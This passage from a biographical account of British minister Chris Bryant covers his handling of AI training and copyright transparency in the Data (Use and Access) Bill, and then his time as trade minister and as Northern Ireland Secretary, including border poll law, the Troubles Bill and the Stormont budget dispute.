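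Amendment 49F addressed this objection by calling for a draft bill instead. Under the text in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, the draft had to make AI companies tell copyright owners which of their works had been used and how the companies had obtained them. It would have covered any company with a significant number of British users, wherever it trained its models. That addressed part of Bryant's worry about training moving abroad, but not the risk that companies would withhold their products from Britain.

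Bryant now said that he could not think of any bill in history that had required a later bill and dictated its contents. But section 16 of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 had given ministers six months to publish a draft bill on environmental principles, and specified that it must set up a body to enforce environmental law. He had a stronger point when he asked who would decide whether the draft bill was good enough.

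He also argued that the whole subject needed its own bill, because music, books and photographs would need different systems and nobody had settled whether works made by AI should have copyright. He pointed out that if a company disclosed what it had copied only by listing billions of web addresses, few artists would be able to use the list. He said the EU had put transparency into law without finding a system that was both proportionate and usable.

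None of this answered Kidron's central point that owners cannot enforce their rights over uses they cannot see. Bryant accepted the premise. Without transparency, he had asked in April, "how can anybody know whether their works have been scraped or not?" In the same debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Intellectual Property* (2025), he declared an interest because several newspapers had reported that Meta used his own writing, from the pirate library Library Genesis. On 10 June he reminded MPs that under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 it is for copyright owners, not the government, to take action over infringement. That strengthened Kidron's case, because owners cannot bring a claim over an infringement they do not know about.

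His objections to how the amendments were drafted, and to using this bill, were reasonable, but they gave copyright owners no more protection in the meantime. When Labour MPs asked him for interim measures, he said he did not know what non-legislative ones would look like.

### Other statements on AI

The Act also covers automated decisions, such as loan refusals made by computer. In February 2025 Bryant told Collins that Labour had added a requirement for "meaningful human involvement" in such decisions. He apologised later in the debate because Whittingdale's bill had also included that requirement. He said Labour had instead added a commitment to have the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, produce a code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

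Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, feared that companies would train AI on people's personal data and call it scientific research. Bryant assured her that the bill gave no blanket approval for this. He was open to a law like those in Tennessee and California against digital imitations of performers, and said the government was inclined to end copyright protection for computer-generated works that have no human author. When he was asked on 25 June 2025 when the government would propose legislation on AI, he said it would do so as soon as it had proposals.

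### After the Act

Bryant had relied heavily on working groups of AI companies and creative businesses. In February 2025 he announced that two had been set up in the past week, and that the one on transparency would start work the following week. In May he said he would like to get two such groups working once Parliament had finished with the bill. Kyle then announced expert groups on 22 May, and on 10 June Bryant told MPs that the government was "already committed to creating two working groups". The first two groups had plainly not settled much. Dame Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, pointed out that the last government had tried the same thing and the AI companies had walked away.

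In April 2025 he had also said he was determined to get a workable system for reserving rights, and suggested that Britain would lead the world if it had one within 12 to 18 months. He left both departments in the reshuffle that September.

Others therefore made the main decisions. Kyle said he had opened the consultation, and he later gave up on its preferred option. In April 2025 the trade publication Complete Music Update (2025) still described Bryant as favouring the exception. On 14 May Labour MPs asked Bryant whether the government had dropped its preference, and he would say only that it was open-minded. Eight days later Kyle told the House he had once thought an opt-out could bring the two sides together, but "I now accept that that is not the case". He regretted naming a preferred option at all, as Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) records.

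On 15 December 2025 Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, made the progress statement the Act required. The full report followed on 18 March 2026, the Act's deadline. In it the government formally abandoned its preferred option, which only about 3% of respondents to the consultation's online survey had backed. Kendall and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, would not commit to legislation until they had more evidence on licensing, court cases and what other countries were doing, according to a summary of their correspondence by Beyond the Vote (2026). Bryant had told peers to wait for a proper bill, but nine months after they gave way the government had not decided whether to introduce one.

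Bryant's insistence that nothing would happen without a workable system made it easier for the government to retreat, though it is hard to identify a major decision on AI and copyright that was his alone. He refused to extend the consultation and shaped the Commons case against Kidron, but the policy he defended belonged to two departments, and his superiors changed it.

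## Trade minister and Northern Ireland Secretary

Bryant became Minister of State at the Department for Business and Trade on 6 September 2025. He replaced Douglas Alexander, who became Scottish Secretary. Alexander replaced Ian Murray, who took over Bryant's work at DSIT and DCMS, including the unresolved dispute over copyright. Peter Kyle moved to the business department as its Secretary of State, so Bryant again worked under him.

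### Ten months at trade

The trade minister is responsible for trade agreements and support for exporters. Bryant took the post after the biggest announcements, as the government had struck deals with India, the United States and the European Union in May 2025 and had signed the Indian one in July.

The clearest result of Bryant's own time as trade minister was an upgraded free trade agreement with South Korea, on which the two countries concluded negotiations on 15 December 2025. The existing agreement largely carried over the terms of the EU's 2011 deal with Korea, which contained little on digital trade. Finishing the upgrade was useful, but the Conservatives had opened the negotiations two years earlier, so Bryant can take credit mainly for concluding them.

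### Into the cabinet

Burnham's office announced Bryant's appointment just after 11pm on 20 July 2026. Hilary Benn, who had held the job since Labour returned to power in 2024, had already said he was leaving and would support the new prime minister from the backbenches.

The first reactions from Belfast and Dublin were therefore mostly about Benn. The Irish Examiner's *Chris Bryant appointed as Northern Ireland Secretary* (2026) quotes Helen McEntee, the Irish foreign minister, praising Benn's warmth and looking forward to working with "his successor". Gavin Robinson leads the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), the largest party that wants Northern Ireland to stay in the UK. He wanted the next Secretary of State to work constructively with everyone while strengthening the Union. Claire Hanna leads the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP), a nationalist party, which favours a united Ireland.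 She said Benn had listened, unlike some of his predecessors, and that she would press his successor on the public finances and on reforming the political institutions. The next day the employers' organisation CBI (2026) congratulated Bryant by name.

*The Rt Hon Sir Chris Bryant MP* lists his new duties, which include national security and the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit trading rules for Northern Ireland. Much of his job involves dealing with people he cannot instruct. Northern Ireland has its own elected Assembly and an Executive, or government, in which unionists and nationalists share power, both based at Stormont in Belfast. This arrangement comes from the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, and the Irish government has a recognised interest in it.

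Bryant first visited Dublin as Secretary of State on 24 August. He met McEntee and the justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, to discuss growth, security and the legacy of the past, according to the government's *Northern Ireland Secretary to emphasise importance of UK-Irish economic ties*. He had dealt with foreign governments as a junior Foreign Office minister, but these talks depended more on his own legal powers.

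### The border poll

A border poll is a referendum on whether Northern Ireland should leave the United Kingdom and join a united Ireland. The power to call one belongs to the Secretary of State, not the prime minister. Nyatanga (2026), in *‘Off the Table’?*, sets out the two rules in Schedule 1 to the Northern Ireland Act 1998:

- The Secretary of State *may* call a poll at any time. This is a discretion, and he can weigh whether a poll would be in the public interest.
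- He *must* call one if it appears likely to him that most of those voting would choose a united Ireland. This is a duty, and the Northern Ireland Court of Appeal held in 2020 that it applies even if he thinks a poll would be against the public interest.

If a majority chose unity, he would have to present Parliament with proposals that the British and Irish governments had agreed. Voters in the Republic would also have to approve.

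Bryant had told Sky News that a border poll "may come at some point". On 21 July, the day after his appointment, he said a poll was "not on my list of priorities at the moment", according to The Irish Times' *Who is Chris Bryant* (2026). He gave a longer answer ten days later in Belfast, on his first official visit. According to Black's *Border poll 'not top of my list of priorities', says Bryant*, he called the criteria "very simple, basically that the Secretary of State thinks that it's the right time". He told reporters he was deliberately avoiding the question of whether he expected a united Ireland, but he ruled out starting a poll "now, or this week, or this month, or, I will suggest, this year".

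"The right time" is a fair description of Bryant's discretion to call a border poll, but a poor description of his duty to call one. If he thought a majority for unity was likely, he would have to call a poll regardless of his other priorities.

Burnham made the same mistake more conspicuously in late August, when he said in Belfast that a unity referendum was "off the table". Nationalists accused him of trying to take away a right guaranteed by the Good Friday Agreement, and unionists were pleased. Bryant denied that the prime minister had made a mistake. According to McCambridge in *Burnham Irish unity remarks were not a mistake, Chris Bryant says*, Bryant said Burnham had been talking about "now" and that both of them were "full square behind every single part of the Good Friday Agreement". This gave Burnham's words a much narrower meaning than most people had heard in them, and Nyatanga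 thought the narrower meaning put the government on firmer constitutional ground.

Unionists can misstate the test too. Jon Burrows, leader of the Ulster Unionist Party, said in September that the Secretary of State could call a poll only if a majority for unity looked likely (4ni, *UUP Leader Says Pressure For Border Poll Must End*, 2026), which leaves out the discretion to call one at other times. Burrows also said there was no credible evidence of such a majority. At least one poll suggests otherwise. IrishCentral cites research for European Movement Ireland in which 63% of respondents in Northern Ireland would vote for a united Ireland in the EU. Mentioning the EU may have raised that figure, since Northern Ireland voted against Brexit, and one poll would be weak grounds for a referendum. But the Act does not specify what evidence the Secretary of State should use, so it is hard to say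 how many such polls would be enough.

By November Bryant was saying that he did not detect the conditions for a poll, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Secretary ‘does not detect’ conditions for a united Ireland poll* (2026). This was a better answer than those he gave in July, which were about his diary, because it addressed whether the test in the Act had been met.

### The Troubles Bill and Drumcree

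Bryant's list of priorities in July included the Troubles Bill. The Troubles were the three decades of violence before the 1998 agreement, in which more than 3,500 people died. In 2023 the Conservative government passed an Act that closed down inquests and civil claims over Troubles deaths. The Act also offered conditional immunity from prosecution to people who gave information to a new investigating commission. All the main Northern Ireland parties opposed the Act, and a Belfast judge ruled in 2024 that the immunity was incompatible with human rights law.

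Benn's bill would repeal the immunity scheme, allow some of the halted inquests to resume and turn the existing commission into a Legacy Commission with new leadership and stronger oversight. It follows a framework that Benn agreed with the Irish government in September 2025, which McEntee called the first comprehensive agreement on the subject in more than a decade.

Veterans' groups and the Conservatives object that the bill exposes elderly former soldiers to new investigations. The government has offered veterans safeguards, such as not having to travel to Northern Ireland to give evidence. Robinson named legacy first among his disagreements with Benn. Many bereaved families distrust the existing commission and would need more than a change of name.

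Within weeks of his appointment, Bryant met several victims' organisations, the Commissioner for Victims and Survivors and veterans' representatives. In *Statement from the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland* he spoke of people in Northern Ireland and Great Britain still living with the Troubles, "often with pain and grief and anger".

He discussed the reform of the Legacy Commission in his speech to Labour's conference on 29 September, which LabourList published as *Sir Chris Bryant addresses party conference for the first time* (2026). Much of the speech was a list of thanks, first to the more than 300,000 people who had served in the army's operation in Northern Ireland, then to police and prison officers, nurses, undertakers and the council staff who collected body parts in plastic bags. Thanking the soldiers first was sensible politics because his bill worried them, but it did not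 answer their objection.

He also attacked Nigel Farage and the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, for promising to leave the European Convention on Human Rights. The Good Friday Agreement requires the Convention to be part of Northern Ireland's law. Bryant had a personal reason to value the Convention, as he had relied on Article 8 in his case against the police over phone hacking.

He told the conference that he had wanted to boast about Northern Ireland's economic growth, but had to talk about Drumcree. The Orange Order, a Protestant organisation, used to march from Drumcree church down the mainly Catholic Garvaghy Road in Portadown. The marches led to serious violence in the 1990s, and the authorities have kept them off the road since 1998. The dispute flared up again in September 2026. "Nobody, nobody, nobody wants Northern Ireland to return to the 1990s," Bryant said. He had been in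 Belfast the day before his speech and flew back that afternoon to talk to both sides, missing Burnham's speech.

The Green Party wanted independent international mediators instead. Brian Walker, a former BBC journalist, wrote in *The Budget deadlock. Are they bluffing or going for bust* (Slugger O'Toole, 2026) that in November the authorities had still not decided whether to prosecute Michelle O'Neill, the Sinn Féin First Minister, over the blocking of Garvaghy Road.

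### The Stormont budget

The budget has been Bryant's most urgent problem, and the one on which he has changed his position most. The UK government pays for most of Northern Ireland's public services through a block grant of about £18 billion a year, and the Executive decides how to spend it. In January 2026 John O'Dowd, the Sinn Féin finance minister, proposed a three-year budget. The other Executive parties would not agree to it because of its effect on services, and departments had been running on contingency budgets since April.

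Bryant said in July that he had come with a "check list", not a "cheque book". The day after that visit, a legal deadline passed, and without a budget the Executive could spend only 95% of the previous year's money. The limit is in cash terms, so rising prices and wages made the real cut larger.

Stormont had been short of money before. FactCheckNI's *Is Stormont underfunded?* cites the think tank Pivotal, which forecast that departments would overspend by about £400 million in 2025–26, plus another £119 million for a police data breach. One-off settlements with London had prevented major overspending in the previous three years. The Treasury's most recent bailout was £400 million, which Stormont has to repay over three years.

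In Dublin, Bryant told reporters that he was "bored with this kind of sticking plaster issue" and wanted a settlement lasting several years (Savage and McCurry, 2026, *UK's Bryant "bored" of Stormont budget "sticking plaster" approach*). The Executive's ministers had signed a joint letter to Burnham asking for fairer funding.

The cheque book came out in September. Love Ballymena's *UK Government puts £1.5bn-plus offer on table to break Stormont budget deadlock* (2026) carried the news on the 24th, and 4ni's *UK Government Puts Forward Over £1.5bn Package For Northern Ireland Executive* (2026) lists what was in it:

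| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Extra funding for the Executive over three years | £1.25 billion |
| Changing how public services work | £150 million |
| Social housing | £100 million |
| Tackling fraud and error in benefits | £75 million |

Bryant pointed out that nearly every other government department was having to make savings, and said the Executive must also find efficiencies and raise more money itself.

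Walker explains that Bryant's £1.25 billion falls far short of the £1.6 billion O'Dowd was demanding because it is spread over three years. Split evenly, it comes to about £417 million a year, which would roughly have covered the overspending Pivotal forecast for 2025–26, excluding the data breach. If Stormont still has to repay the Treasury's £400 million over the same period, about a third of the annual sum would go back to the Treasury.

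Bryant also wanted the Executive to raise £200 million, which Walker thought impossible halfway through the financial year. It would also be politically difficult, because Sinn Féin opposes water charges and would not let bus fares rise even in line with inflation, and there is an Assembly election in May 2027.

On 28 October Bryant called a deal "a no-brainer". Without a deal, Northern Ireland would miss a cost-of-living payment, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Ireland to miss out on cost-of-living payment* (2026). Three weeks later he warned of an "impending crisis" if nobody set a budget, but dismissed the idea that this strengthened the case for a united Ireland.

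The crisis he meant is practical, because the Assembly has to pass a budget law for departments to go on spending. Its Finance Committee heard that time was running short and that the Executive would run out of cash in the New Year. In 4ni's *SDLP Urges Ministers To Rule Out London-Set Budget* (2026), Matthew O'Toole, the SDLP leader of the opposition at Stormont, said that wages could go unpaid and that it was already too late to pay public sector rises before Christmas. He mostly blamed the Executive, but in SDLP's *O'Toole* he also said that the UK government "is not blameless" and called on Bryant to respond seriously and urgently.

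By mid-November there was talk that Bryant was about to impose a budget. The UK Parliament has passed budgets for Northern Ireland before, most recently in 2023, but at times when there was no Executive. Overruling a sitting Executive would be a much bigger step, and Walker doubted that the UK government could lawfully impose austerity and new taxes without suspending the Assembly.

Walker guessed, plausibly, that if anyone was bluffing, it was Bryant. He had started by offering nothing and had reached £1.5 billion in two stages, so the parties had some reason to wait for a third. Bryant was right about the sticking plasters, but raising the offer each time the Executive refuses to decide also rewards delay. On 23 November, O'Toole was still asking the First Ministers to rule out a budget set in London.

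### The jokes

Bryant's manner has itself attracted attention, and the Northern Ireland Office's *The Secretary of State's speech to the British Irish Association Conference* (2026) is a good example of it. Speaking in Oxford on 4 September, he described a man at a "very posh" event who had been dreading his speech and then congratulated him on being "actually adequate". Bryant said that being adequate was now his ambition as Secretary of State. He added that he had performed many baptisms as a priest, but never one of fire. He had just seen the Bayeux Tapestry, which shows Harold swearing an oath to William of Normandy on holy relics, and said the lesson was that an agreement is better in writing.

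Some of this humour is useful. Joking about his own inadequacy was a graceful way for Bryant to praise Benn, his popular predecessor. In the same speech he argued seriously that how people tell history depends on who gets to tell it, which matters a good deal to a minister responsible for a Troubles Bill.

In *'Irony klaxon'*, published in the Irish Times on 26 November, Newton Emerson (2026) saw shades of Mo Mowlam in Bryant's political style. Mowlam, Labour's Northern Ireland Secretary during the Good Friday Agreement negotiations, was famous for her informality. The comparison is only partly flattering, because the public loved Mowlam but many unionist politicians never trusted her. Emerson could also begin to imagine Bryant making a pointed joke about the border poll at the government's expense.

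Bryant says he is "not going to make any apologies for cracking a few jokes", and on most subjects he hardly needs to. A border poll is different because the law makes calling one depend on his own opinion, so both sides will study anything he says about it for a sign of what he thinks.
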